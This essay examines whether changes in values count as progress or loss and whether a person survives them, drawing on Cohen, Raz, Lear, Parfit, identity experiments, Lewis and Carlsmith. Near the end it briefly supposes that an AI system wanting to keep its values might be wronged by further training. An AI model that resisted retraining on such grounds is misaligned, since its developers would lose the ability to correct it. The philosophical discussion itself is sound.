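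Even so, the criterion is not completely neutral, because it assumes that self-determination is valuable. The Superhappies care little about individual choice and would see no great need to let people back out. People who think children should inherit their ancestors' faith may also object to leaving so much to the individual. The best defence is probably that the criterion requires less agreement than judging the values themselves. A Catholic and an atheist who disagree about whose values are better can still agree that neither should use drugs to change the other's mind.

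Ammann's criterion can't establish whether a conversion in either direction would be progress. Suppose one country gives up meat after decades of open debate, and another gives it up but goes back to it after an equally open debate. Both may have changed legitimately, but they can't both have ended up with the better view of animals. Under Anderson's tests, a history of learning would count in favour of one result, but only if there is something to learn, which Ammann's criterion leaves open.

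A change can also be an improvement even if the process behind it was indefensible. If the dean's brainwashers had worked on a slaveholder in 1850, and the next morning he had freed everyone he owned, those people would have been just as free as if an argument had persuaded him.

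## How an improvement can still contain a loss

A change can destroy something good even if it makes people's lives better and nobody forced it on them. The reluctant father may be right to be glad of his child, but his old evenings talking with friends may also have been worth having. On the sixth view, people can reasonably regret such a loss even when the change was for the better.

Someone who swaps a ten-pound note for a twenty has nothing to regret, because the twenty buys everything the ten would have bought. If all good things were like banknotes, any improvement would fully make up for what was given up. People who hold the sixth view therefore have to explain why some goods are different.

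### Cohen's bias towards what exists

The socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. According to the *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of his papers, he wrote the essay after someone proposed that All Souls, his Oxford college, accept outside funding.

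Cohen gives three reasons for the bias. The main one is that people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for its beauty or usefulness. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo could have destroyed his *David* and used the same rare material to carve an even finer *Eve*. If only the amount of beauty mattered, he should have done it, but on Cohen's view doing so would fail to value *David* itself. The second reason is that people can value a thing because of their own connection with it, as a bride may keep a wedding dress she will never wear again. The third is that people should accept some things as given and not try to control everything.

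Cohen allows that a replacement may be so much better that people should choose it despite the bias, though they should still lament what they gave up. He also says that justice always overrides the bias. He doesn't oppose all change, and wanted All Souls to remain what it is, but not exactly as it is. Pugh and colleagues suggest that the college could install electric lights without losing its identity but could not turn its chapel into a gym. In a passage quoted in *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry 2007), Cohen declines to say how much weight the bias should have in practice. We therefore can't conclude from his argument alone that a particular reform sacrifices too much.

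Cohen also applies the idea to human nature. He would not want to remove all our bad features, partly because they belong to the package that makes humans the particular creatures we cherish. Akon could say something similar about embarrassment and heartbreak. But people sometimes have to give up one part of the package to keep another. Pugh and colleagues describe Charles, whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage. Therapy has failed, so he takes a drug that makes him less envious. He changes himself to protect his marriage, which he values much more than his envy.

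### Putting a number on the bias

In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection, Bader (2013) treats Cohen's bias as a bonus in value that a good thing has because it exists. On this view, people should replace it only with something that is better by more than the bonus. Suppose a town's old theatre is worth 100, plus a bonus of 20. The town should keep it if the replacement is worth 110, but not if the replacement is worth 125.

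The new theatre will exist too once the town has built it, and this creates a difficulty. If the town makes the mistake of building the one worth 110, that theatre gets its own bonus of 20, for a total of 130. The old one's total was only 120, so the townspeople should dread the change beforehand and be glad of it afterwards. Having made this small improvement, they should also now turn down a larger one, the theatre worth 125, although it would have been good enough to replace the original.

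Bader thinks it is more promising to say that existing things have a status people should respect, not just more value. This also seems to explain loss better. If the old theatre's importance were only an amount in a total, a large enough gain elsewhere would cancel it and leave nothing to lament.

### Goods that depend on a practice

In *The Practice of Value*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2001) gives another reason why a gain may not make up for a loss. He argues that some values exist only if people keep up, or once kept up, a social practice that sustains them. When Haydn transformed the string quartet, a form of excellence came into being with the practice of writing, playing and listening to such music. He didn't discover one that already existed. Raz thinks the same is true of opera and of some kinds of close friendship.

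Some values don't need a practice of their own. Raz's examples include a pleasant sensation, a beautiful sunset and the worth of a person. People can also be free without anyone realising it. But he thinks the values that give a life meaning do depend on practices, directly or indirectly. Being a teacher can give someone's life meaning, while merely not being a murderer can't.

Raz thinks a value remains after its practice ends. The practices that produced Greek tragedy ended long ago, but people can still learn from the surviving plays what made a tragedy good. But living by such a value is much harder once the practice is gone. A modern playwright can admire and imitate Sophocles, but can't compete with him at an Athenian festival before citizens who grew up with the form.

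Raz also holds that many good things are incompatible, so no person or society can have them all. Features that make a Byzantine church excellent would spoil a Gothic one. If a city pulls down a fine Byzantine church and builds a Gothic one, it gains one kind of excellence and loses another. Often nobody can say which kind is better. The change might still be an improvement for some other reason, perhaps because the new church has room for the poor.

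The loss may also come long before the gain. Raz observes that people who abandon familiar values for a vision of something better rarely get what they imagined. New ways of living well take shape slowly, as people repeat them and respond to each other, and until they have formed, people may have little definite enough to live by.

### The Crow after the buffalo

In *Radical Hope*, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear (2006) examines what happened to the Crow, a people of the western United States who hunted buffalo and fought neighbouring tribes. Near the end of the nineteenth century, they gave up this life under pressure and moved onto a reservation. In *A Different Kind of Courage*, a review of the book, the philosopher Charles Taylor (2007) writes that many of the Crow survived but their culture was gone. Their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white friend, Frank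 Linderman, in the late 1920s. He said that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "After this nothing happened."

A great deal did happen. Plenty Coups took up farming and went to Washington to argue for his people's land. Lear asks what could still make his statement true, and looks for the answer in what the Crow meant by courage. A Crow warrior could count coups in battle by planting a coup-stick in the ground and refusing to retreat from it, or by touching an armed enemy with it before trying to hurt him. On the reservation, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but with no enemies to fight and no hunting territory to defend, he would not be counting coups.

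The same thing happened to much of the rest of Crow life. Young men had proved themselves by stealing horses from rival tribes, which was now a crime. Even cooking a meal had helped prepare people to hunt or fight. The Christian Century's *What does it mean to hope?* quotes Lear's conclusion that the Crow had no important first-person story to tell about the years that followed. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she had beaten her granddaughter with a saddle strap for running off to a dance. She hoped it had helped, but she was ashamed. *When the buffalo went away* quotes her as saying, "I am trying to live a life I do not understand."

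At first, the Crow kept the value but lost the conditions for acting on it. Plenty Coups presumably admired a brave warrior as much as ever. Their values changed later, as children grew up never expecting to fight. The United States also wronged the Crow, which was a separate matter from this loss. If a disease had killed the buffalo and the tribes had freely made peace, nobody would have wronged the Crow, but their warriors would still have had no way to count coups. Returning the land would have partly righted the injustice, but it would not have brought back that form of courage.

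The end of war between the Crow and other tribes was good in itself, because young men no longer died in raids. But the Crow also lost land and independence, so the change was not an improvement overall. If the tribes had agreed to peace themselves and kept their land, most people would call it progress, even though it would still have ended the counting of coups.

Lear's title refers to Plenty Coups's hope that the Crow would find a good way to live, although he could not yet say what it would be. As a boy he had dreamed that the buffalo vanished and that he should learn from the chickadee, a small bird that listens well and learns from others' mistakes. Lear argues that the dream gave him a reason to change that came from Crow tradition, and that it took courage to face a future he could not yet picture. In Raz's terms, the general value of courage outlasted the specific form the Crow had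 known. That seems right, but people can pursue a general value only through some specific form, and for years many of the Crow may not have had one. A warrior might also have said that he admired patience and listening but did not consider them courage.

### Good things inside unjust practices

Cohen argues that his defense of existing things doesn't protect slavery, because it covers only things that are valuable and because justice comes first in any case. Raz could give a similar answer. Practices create ways of betraying and exploiting people as well as ways of being a good friend, so the fact that people keep up a practice doesn't show that it sustains anything good.

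Bad practices often have good things in them, so ending them can involve a loss. Chinese women embroidered tiny shoes for bound feet, sometimes with great skill, and when foot-binding ended, the craft lost its purpose. On Cohen's view, we can regret the end of that craft without thinking it gave anyone any reason to bind another girl's feet. The fictional Babyeaters are a more extreme example, because their honour and friendship grew out of eating their children. Stopping them might destroy something valuable in those friendships. It would still be right to save the children, and the rescuers could admit that the Babyeaters had lost something.

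Cohen's reply works only for people who already know what is valuable and just. To answer a Babyeater, he would need some other standard, such as moral truth or the children's welfare.

Bader asks whether there should also be a bias against bad things that exist. If existing counts in favour of a good theatre, perhaps it counts against a bad one. The town should then sometimes replace a bad theatre with a slightly worse one, because the worse one doesn't exist yet. Repeating this could leave it with a dreadful theatre. Cohen could avoid the problem by limiting the bias to good things, but Bader points out that Cohen would then have to explain why bad things are different.

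Accounts of loss can also mislead, because the people who did well out of an old way of life tend to remember it most fondly and are often the ones who write about it. A landowner may sincerely mourn the closeness of village life before the servants left for the city. His account is some evidence that something good has gone, but we should also find out how the servants remember that life.

### Attachment or perception

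Perhaps people feel a loss only because they were attached to what they had. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, explains most of Cohen's bias this way. People put time and attention into the things around them and come to rely on them, so losing them hurts. People can become attached even to things of no special value, as Cohen was to a particular pencil eraser.

Quigley's account handles one case better than Cohen's. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) discusses a case in which All Souls has recently changed beyond recognition and Cohen can press a button to restore it. It seems a conservative would press it, even if the new college were just as good. But a bias towards what exists would favour the new college. If attachment is what matters, people have a reason to restore the old college while they still miss it, and that reason fades as they get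 used to the new one.

The same feature makes attachment a weak defence against anyone who wants to rewrite values. If the only loss is that people miss what they had, the Superhappies could prevent it by removing the attachment along with the pain. Quigley thinks the tendency to form attachments is worth keeping, because someone who was always ready to trade a spouse or a home for a better one would probably be miserable. But this is a reason to keep forming attachments, and people could form them just as well to whatever came next.

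One way to test whether attachment fully explains conservative feelings is to imagine a case without it. O'Brien's *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) describes two "mirrored histories". In the first, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it is destroyed. In the second, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for an equally long time in both, so if the second history seems better, destruction seems bad in itself. O'Brien thinks that people who share Cohen's attitude will prefer the second. Quigley accepts that some may, but doubts that such an abstract preference could explain the strong conservative feelings people have in ordinary life. Reactions to an infinite past are also hard to trust.

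Sophocles wrote more than a hundred plays, and only seven survive complete. Nobody alive has seen the others, so nobody can be attached to them in Quigley's sense, but it seems reasonable to regret their loss because they were probably good. That doesn't mean we should prefer an old play to a better new one just because the old one exists. People may well favour what they already have because of attachment or status quo bias. But they can still be right that something valuable has gone, even if they overestimate how hard they should have fought to keep it.

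### People who no longer miss it

A Crow nurse today might never have wanted to count coups. By Plenty Coups's old ideals, her life would lack something important. If her welfare depends only on her own attitudes, that lack doesn't make her worse off. Raz would allow that she might be missing a good without knowing it, since he thinks whole cultures can miss goods unknown to them.

But everyone misses out on countless goods, and we don't mourn, for example, the wonderful art forms that presumably nobody will ever invent. Raz's account suggests why a dead practice is different. He sees no waste in a friendship that never forms, but he thinks a novel's value goes unfulfilled if nobody ever reads it. Since he also holds that values outlast their practices, a great warrior's excellence is more like the unread novel. Something of value has gone to waste, even if nobody alive is worse off.

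Whether the nurse is worse off depends largely on what else she can do with her life. If she has demanding work, close friends and a part in Crow ceremonies, she has several ways of living well, and nobody could have every good way of life. If the old practices had disappeared and left her with very little, she would be worse off even if she didn't know what her ancestors had.

The loss would go deeper if people could no longer understand what they had given up. The nurse can read about Plenty Coups and see why his people admired him, because she knows what it is to be afraid and to stand firm. If the Superhappies removed embarrassment and heartbreak, humans would still have their old novels about love, but after a few generations readers might not understand why the characters were unhappy. Those readers would be unable to judge whether their ancestors had been right to give those feelings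 up.

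## Whether a person survives a change in what they value

Akon can't see why some of his crew would rather die than let the Superhappies change them, because he expects to survive the change and just have different feelings. Those crew members may have expected the Superhappies to replace them with somebody else.

If new values make a new person, changing someone's values resembles replacing them. The later person's approval may be useful evidence, but it isn't the earlier person's consent. Judging the change by welfare also becomes harder, since Bykvist's emigrant gains from moving only if the enthusiastic woman abroad is the same person who left the village. Survival matters less to a moral realist, who can say that freeing slaves was right whether or not the slaveholder's old self survived. It also matters little to Gandhi, who refuses the murder pill to prevent killings, not to preserve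 himself.

### Continuity, connectedness and no further fact

Parfit thinks a person's survival consists of ordinary facts about body and mind, some of which come in degrees. He rejects what most people believe, that anyone alive next year must be either them or somebody else, even if nobody can find out which.

The mental facts are direct connections between a person at two times. A woman may remember yesterday's swim, carry out an intention she formed last week, or still have a belief or trait that she had as a girl. Psychological connectedness consists of such connections, and there can be thousands of them or only one. Parfit calls it strong if the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. On the account of identity he prefers,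 a later person is the same person as an earlier one if the two are psychologically continuous and nobody else is also continuous with the earlier one.

Suppose a typical person has 1,000 direct connections with themselves the day before, so that 500 are enough for strong connectedness. A man of sixty may have only 100 with himself at twenty, but if he never fell below 500 from one day to the next, the chain is unbroken and he is the same person. So he could replace every value he had at twenty and survive, if he did it gradually. Even a sudden change might not break the chain. If the dean's brainwashers altered Beth's hundred deepest commitments overnight and left everything else alone, 900 of her 1,000 connections would remain. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) allows that some connections are stronger than others, so a lifelong commitment could count for more than the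 memory of a breakfast, but he gives no scale for weighing them.

Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, summarises Parfit's answer to the objection that survival depends on a further fact, such as having the same soul. In Parfit's example, surgeons replace a man's cells, a few at a time, with cells like Greta Garbo's, until the person on the table has a body, memories and character just like hers. If survival depended on a further fact, replacing a few more cells would at some point have to make the difference between life and death. A believer in souls can accept this and add that nobody could locate the point. Parfit finds it easier to believe that in the middle cases the question "Am I about to die?" has no answer. On his view, someone who knew which cells and memories remained would already know everything there was to know.

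Parfit also imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. Both people who wake up remember his life and have his character. They can't both be him, because they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Yet if only one transplant had worked, he would have survived, and a second success can hardly be as bad as death. He concludes that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity.

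Parfit thinks it doesn't matter what causes the connections. Artificial eyes that gave a blind person the same experiences and true beliefs as ordinary sight would be just as good. A narrower view requires the normal cause, so a radical and unwanted change of character would break continuity if it came from tampering with the brain, but not if it came from growing older. That view would treat Beth's case differently from the reluctant father's. Parfit rejects it, but his list of connections still allows a difference between Beth and Daniel. When Daniel taught himself to love jazz, he was carrying out an earlier intention, which is itself a direct connection. Beth never intended to acquire the values that the brainwashers gave her.

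Parfit wants more from survival than psychological continuity. He could stop loving everyone he now loves without breaking that continuity, and he would greatly regret the change. He would also rather lose his memory than have surgery that gave him a very different and obnoxious character. But he would welcome some changes that left him less connected to his future self, such as hypnosis that rid him of untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life.

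How much Parfit's relation to a later person matters to him therefore depends on how closely they are connected and on how good he now thinks that person's features are. In another example, two people grow into one body while unconscious, and their opposed traits cancel out. A man who lives only for socialism and Wagner fuses with a conservative who hates Wagner, and the person who wakes up is a tone-deaf floating voter. Parfit thinks this may be nearly as bad as death for the socialist. Fusing with someone else might change him just as much but be better than ordinary survival.

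### The Nineteenth Century Russian

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit also describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. She should regard her husband then as only a later self, not as the man now asking for her promise. She promises. By middle age his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise.

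Parfit accepts that the older Russian could normally release his wife from her promise. People of sound mind can do this even if they earlier asked for any release to be ignored. A general may order his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order, but if he then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something clouds a person's judgement, so if a friend has made you promise never to give him cigarettes, you can refuse when he begs. But the older Russian is thinking clearly and simply disagrees with his younger self. Parfit argues that if his wife still believes he can't release her, she must think that in some sense she made her promise to somebody else. She loved and married the young man, and would feel that she was betraying him if she broke her promise. She is like someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children.

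Parfit agrees that the young socialist and the older Russian are the same person, but he thinks this is a superficial truth, and compares it with kinship. In one sense a distant cousin is as much a relative as a daughter is, but a man may leave more money to his daughter because she is a closer relative. Similarly, the older Russian is the same person as the young socialist but isn't closely connected to him in the ways that matter most to his wife.

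### Whom the promise binds

Many readers will feel that this gives too little weight to the fact that he is the same man. He has the young man's memories and parents, and he inherits the estates because he is the heir. According to Tobia's *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect* (2015), Allen Buchanan denies that our reaction is best explained by our regarding the two men as different people. The wife might think, for instance, that the peasants now have a claim to the land, which would give her a good reason to refuse her husband without any theory about selves.

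Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's account of promising for the sake of argument and concludes that the story of the young Russian no longer works. If the older man is a separate self, the young man had no right to give away that self's inheritance, because on Parfit's account people can bind only themselves. This complaint applies even though only his wife made a promise, because he deliberately arranged for another self to lose the land.

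The wife will have changed too. Beck supposes that about twenty years separate the promise from the request, and Parfit says he remembers few of his experiences from twenty years earlier. If time has weakened the husband's connection to the young man, it has probably also weakened the wife's connection to the young woman who promised, and therefore her obligation. Beck also argues that if the man she married no longer exists, she is his widow, but the document requires the consent of a wife. Couples could promise to care for each other's later selves, but Parfit doubts that people can bind their own later selves in the same way.

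Parfit can answer some of this by insisting that closeness to an earlier self is a matter of degree. The wife has kept her ideals, so she may be much closer to her younger self than her husband is to his. But Beck points out that the husband still has many of his memories, traits and projects, and that his wife made her promise to the whole man, not just to the socialist in him. He therefore keeps some right to release her, just as she keeps some duty to refuse. Beck sees no way to tell whether the right and the duty cancel out. This seems right, and it means that on Parfit's own account the wife should feel divided rather than absolutely bound.

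There is also something troubling about letting people hold their older selves to what they believed at twenty-five. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) argues that earlier and later selves are equally entitled to live by their own principles. Someone whose core principles have changed may abandon her earlier plans, and would be inauthentic if she carried them out. The earlier self should also avoid choices that would prevent a later self from living by different principles. For example, a girl who wants to be a professional athlete can specialise, but should also get an education that would let her do something else. By this standard, the young Russian could give away most of the land but should leave his later self enough to live on. However, Viganò's rules are for decisions about one's own life, and this decision also greatly affects the peasants.

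Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, gives a different reason for treating the two men as one. She thinks that even if no deep fact makes her identical to whoever will occupy her body in the future, she has practical reasons to regard that person as the same rational agent. The young Russian seems to do this when he disposes of estates he doesn't yet own, since he can't easily rely on inheriting them while denying that the heir will be him.

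### Partly like death, and less bad than death seemed

Parfit agrees with the Russian that some events within a life are, in certain ways, like death. He quotes a passage in which Proust's narrator dreads losing the friends he loves, and dreads even more that he will one day not mind. The narrator thinks such indifference would be a real death of the self, followed by the resurrection of a different one. Akon's crew could have said the same about the happiness the Superhappies promised them, since the less they missed their old lives, the more of themselves they would have lost.

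But Parfit also gives Akon a reason to be less afraid. When Parfit believed in the further fact, his life seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he stopped believing in it, the walls disappeared, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people. He now thinks his death will mean only that no later experiences have certain direct links to his present ones. People will still remember him and may act on his advice. A change of values breaks fewer of those links than death does, and if Parfit is right, breaking them matters less than most people suppose. Akon could also be glad that somebody happy would be alive after the change, whether or not that person was him.

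Parfit's account suggests that a deep change in values is more like death than people realise, but also that death is less bad than they think. He describes the claim about death as an effect on his own feelings and says that others may react differently. Suikkanen notes that Susan Wolf, Robert Adams and Mark Johnston argue that people would be no less important even if Parfit were right about identity.

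Parfit also rejects the extreme view that survival would be worthless without a further fact. The philosopher Richard Swinburne claimed that mere continuity surely has no value in itself. Parfit replies that psychological connections seem trivial only when compared with the further fact, just as the moon looks faint in daylight but may be the brightest thing in the sky after sunset. This again supports the frightened crew. If survival only ever consisted of memories, loves and ideals, losing many of them could be among the worst things that can happen to someone.

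In the same paper he argues that it isn't irrational to care less about parts of one's future that will be less connected to one's present self. Akon could therefore reasonably give less weight to the happiness he would feel after the change. But he could also give less weight to anything bad that happened to him then, so this is no reason to refuse the offer. Parfit's other idea, that the value of a later self depends partly on its features, is more useful. Akon would keep most of his memories and plans, lose pain and embarrassment, and come to want to eat infants. How close this change is to death depends largely on how much he now minds becoming such a person.

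### Experiments on moral traits and identity

Most people seem to treat values as especially important to whether someone remains the same person, although a simple count of connections gives them no special importance. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five studies of this with American participants. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each person read one of five versions of the story and then rated the claim that the patient was still Jim, from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement. The average was 2.3 when Jim's mind was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, and 3.7 both when he had lost all his desires and when he had lost his memories. It was 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience, the only average above the neutral midpoint of 4.

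In another study, 209 people imagined pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (completely different). In a third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much each change had altered the friend's true self.

| What changed | A pill removes the trait | A friend forty years later |
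|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| Personality | 51.8% | 45.3% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Memories | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Perception | 37.7% | 29.7% |

The scores for single traits fit the distinction between tastes and ideals. Losing a liking for rock music scored 29.3 per cent, and losing empathy for the suffering of others scored 64.3. Losing the ability to feel pain scored 57.6, far above losing smell or colour vision and about the same as losing virtuousness. These participants would probably have thought that the Superhappies' offer changed people a great deal even without the part about infants.

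The other two studies used supernatural stories. When 318 people imagined Jim's soul moving into a new body, they thought his moral traits were the most likely to go with it. Another 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation. They chose honesty in 89 per cent of the trials that included it, and creativity, the most popular trait unrelated to morality, in 47 per cent. Believing in souls or reincarnation made no difference to these patterns.

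*The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists Feldman and Wong's successful 2025 replication of this research. However, Taylor, Kalbach and Rose found in three studies that judgements of identity depended directly on whether someone had kept his purpose, not on his moral character. Jim's case is also more extreme than most changes of values, because he can no longer tell right from wrong. The change in the friend who has become cruel or more honest after forty years is closer to that of a religious or political convert.

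### Changes for the worse and for the better

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, an American railway worker. He survived, but his character reportedly became so much worse that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Some philosophers take this as a sign that a large enough change can end a person's identity. Tobia suspected that people were also responding to the fact that Gage had changed for the worse.

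He randomly gave 140 people one of two stories. In one, a kind man called Phineas becomes cruel after the accident, and in the other a cruel Phineas becomes kind. Participants then chose a point on a scale from 1 (he is the same person) to 7 (the original Phineas no longer exists). The average was 3.26 when he became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, a statistically significant but modest difference. People saw the worsening as a greater threat to identity, but both averages are on the "same person" side of the scale.

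Tobia ran the same test on another 140 people using Parfit's story of the Russian. Half read the original, and half read a reversed version in which the young man wants to keep the land from the peasants and the older man wants to give it to them. Participants were more willing to say that the man was the same person when he had become more generous. The average rating was 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed story, where a lower rating meant stronger agreement that he was the same person.

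This result is harder to interpret, because Tobia tied identity to the promise. Participants had to say either that the two men were the same person and the wife was free, or that they were different people and she was bound. In Parfit's story the peasants get the land if she is bound, and in the reversed story they get it if she is free. Participants who simply wanted the peasants to have the land would have produced the same pattern without thinking about identity.

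Better evidence comes from research on the "true self", the part of someone that seems to be who they really are. In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found that people think a change for the better reflects someone's true self more than a change for the worse does. Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of their studies in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* and found the same effect, but smaller, according to FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*. When participants chose between fixed answers, whether the change was for better or worse accounted for about 39% of the relevant variation in the original study and 20% in the replication.

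But people sometimes treat improvements as disrupting identity. In the pill study, removing psychopathy changed a person more than removing any other trait, at 73.6 per cent, and losing psychopathy is surely an improvement. *Investigating the Moral Self* describes a study by Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols in which moral change in either direction disrupted identity more than memory loss did. People may think that a cured psychopath is very different from before and also closer to his true self.

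### Whether the verdict comes first

None of these experiments can show whether souls or other further facts exist. Parfit expects most people to believe in a further fact and thinks they are wrong, so a survey confirming that they believe in one would not count against him. It also isn't clear that participants meant their answers literally. *One—But Not the Same* distinguishes being one and the same individual from being similar in character, and "the same person" can ordinarily mean either. A man back from a good holiday may say he is a new man without meaning that he is a different individual. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe suggests that people apply two standards, so that Gage is the same man in one sense but not in another.

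We can still learn from the experiments which changes people care about. This matters if Parfit is right that survival is only a set of connections, because people then have to decide how much each connection counts. They seem to give a great deal of weight to kindness and honesty and very little to taste in music.

Tobia thinks his results leave two options. If the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, our reactions to Gage and the Russian are unreliable, because something irrelevant influences them. If direction does matter, whether a person survives depends partly on whether the change was an improvement. The second option is hard to accept, since Gage after his accident was still his mother's son and still owed the same taxes.

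On both options, it is risky to argue that a change of values is bad because the old person would not survive it. Someone who says the Superhappies would replace humanity may say so because they already dislike the result. A person who welcomed the change could say that humans were becoming what they had always been underneath the pain. The older Russian might likewise say that socialism was a phase and that he has come to his senses. Strohminger and Nichols cite evidence that people's moral beliefs affect which changes they attribute to someone's true self. The two sides would therefore probably disagree about who had survived for the same reason they disagreed about the values.

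One way to guard against this is to imagine the change in reverse. Suppose humans captured a Superhappy and altered her so that she could grieve, feel embarrassed and value her own company. Someone who thinks Akon would die by becoming like the Superhappies should think she has died too. If it seems to them instead that she has finally grown up, they are objecting to what Akon would become, and they need to explain what is wrong with it.

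## When one group or generation sets the values of others

The people whom the brainwashed slaveholder freed would have had little reason to care who changed his mind. But it often seems to matter who is behind a change. Suppose a fever leaves a woman with no interest in the career she loved and a new devotion to looking after other people. Her employer, who likes devoted staff, could have caused the same change with a drug. Her later life might go equally well either way. But the employer would have wronged her, whereas nobody wrongs her if the cause is a fever, and he could drug her again if her new values stopped suiting him.

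His power over her is therefore a danger in itself, on top of whatever the drug did. The danger would be far greater if one generation could choose the values of everyone born after it.

### C. S. Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1944) starts from a school English textbook in which pupils read that someone who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. Lewis feared that children who absorbed this would come to think of all values as mere feelings. He opposed this view with the moral law that he found in all the great traditions, which he called the Tao. People who accept it can discover faults in themselves. Lewis, for example, did not enjoy the company of small children, and he regarded this as a defect, like being tone deaf.

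In the last part of the book, Lewis considers what would happen if people who rejected this moral law gained control of human nature. He argues that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Contraception, for instance, gives the living power over future generations, because the living can decide who will exist and could even breed selectively. A generation that had mastered heredity and education could make its descendants whatever it pleased. Those descendants might inherit wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have determined how they would want to use them. Lewis imagines a few hundred planners deciding for billions of people.

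Lewis calls these planners conditioners. Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but they thought the standards they taught applied to themselves too. The conditioners see conscience as another natural process, which they can produce in any form they like. Their own sense of duty can't guide that choice, because they are also deciding whether people should keep one. Lewis expects them to fall back on their impulses, especially the desire for pleasure. Since those impulses come from nature, he concludes that humanity's final conquest of nature would leave humanity under nature's control.

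Lewis illustrates the difference with a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country, and who believes it himself. Lewis calls such teaching initiation, and compares it to grown birds teaching young ones to fly. Someone else might think the sentiment worthless but want young men to feel it because their deaths are useful to the survivors. That person is conditioning them, much as a poultry-keeper raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

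The employer is plainly what Lewis calls a poultry-keeper. He wants better staff, and doesn't think the woman had failed to see the value of devotion. But sincerity can't be all that matters, since a Babyeater father believes what he teaches, and the cult that made Elsa love jazz may have loved it too. Lewis also agrees with Plato and Aristotle that children must learn to feel the right things before they can reason about them, so a sincere teacher may bypass a child's judgement just as a cynical one does. The more important difference between the employer and the Roman father is that the father accepts a standard his son can later use against him. The son can ask whether this particular war is worth dying in, and the father owes him an answer.

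### What remains without moral realism

Carlsmith discusses Lewis because he thinks people alive today might end up in a position like that of Lewis's conditioners. If people today build very powerful AI systems and choose the systems' values, they could influence the future more than any earlier generation did. Carlsmith also asks how much of Lewis's argument depends on moral realism.

If moral realism is true, conditioners who ignored moral truth might do something terrible. Even if they happened to choose well, they would be imposing their own will rather than helping later people recognise what everyone ought to recognise. Carlsmith takes both worries seriously. He leans towards anti-realism, but he is unsure enough to want humanity to be able to notice if it is wrong.

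If realism is false, Lewis's warning that power without objective values is tyranny is bad news, but not a reason to believe in objective values. It would also apply to the Roman father, who would be passing on only his own preference. Carlsmith admits that anti-realists have trouble explaining how moral argument differs from conditioning. They could limit themselves to helping people see what follows from values they already hold, but small children have few settled values. Carlsmith compares children to clay and thinks adults are partly clay too, since friends, lovers and artists shape what other people care about. An anti-realist who rejected all such influence as tyranny would have to give up friendship.

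Carlsmith thinks anti-realists can still draw most of the distinctions that matter. They can ask how an influence works, and whether people agreed to it, understood it and were free to walk away. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. Realists need these distinctions too, because even a true morality might not permit anyone to hold people down and reprogram them until they accepted it. This seems right, and it means that Lewis's strongest examples don't depend on his metaethics.

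Carlsmith also answers the point about duty. People who could stop themselves loving joy can still be guided by that love while they have it, and can refuse to start loving cruelty because they don't want a cruel world. Gandhi refuses the murder pill for the same kind of reason. This answer is less reassuring when the conditioners already have bad values, since people who love obedience can be guided by that love too.

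Carlsmith thinks Lewis overlooks the difference between changing people and choosing which people will exist. Suppose someone can create either Alice, who would care only about making paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy and beauty and be glad to be alive. Choosing Bob is very different from breaking into Alice's house and changing her brain, because it overrides nobody's existing values. Bob is also as free as anyone else, since he can think for as long as he likes before he acts and would have had the same abilities if chance had produced him.

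This is a good reply to the idea that Bob must be a slave, but Carlsmith agrees that it doesn't make every such choice acceptable. A dictator might populate the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. He would override nobody's values and every copy would be glad to exist, so Bob's gladness can't be enough to justify creating him. Lewis's conditioners would also control education, which shapes children who already exist. Carlsmith raises a similar problem about AI. Developers sometimes say they are creating a Bob, but they train a system by adjusting it over and over. If the system came to matter morally and wanted to keep its values, further training might be more like the attack on Alice.

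### Whether anyone can decline to choose

Carlsmith doubts that leaving later generations alone, an obvious way to avoid becoming a conditioner, is as innocent as it sounds. If some people step back, the values of the future will come from chance, natural selection, the side effects of other choices, and the people who don't step back. Those people have no better claim to decide, and nature is not obviously a better guide, since it also produced smallpox and dementia. He grants that nature has one advantage, since it can't dominate or oppress anybody.

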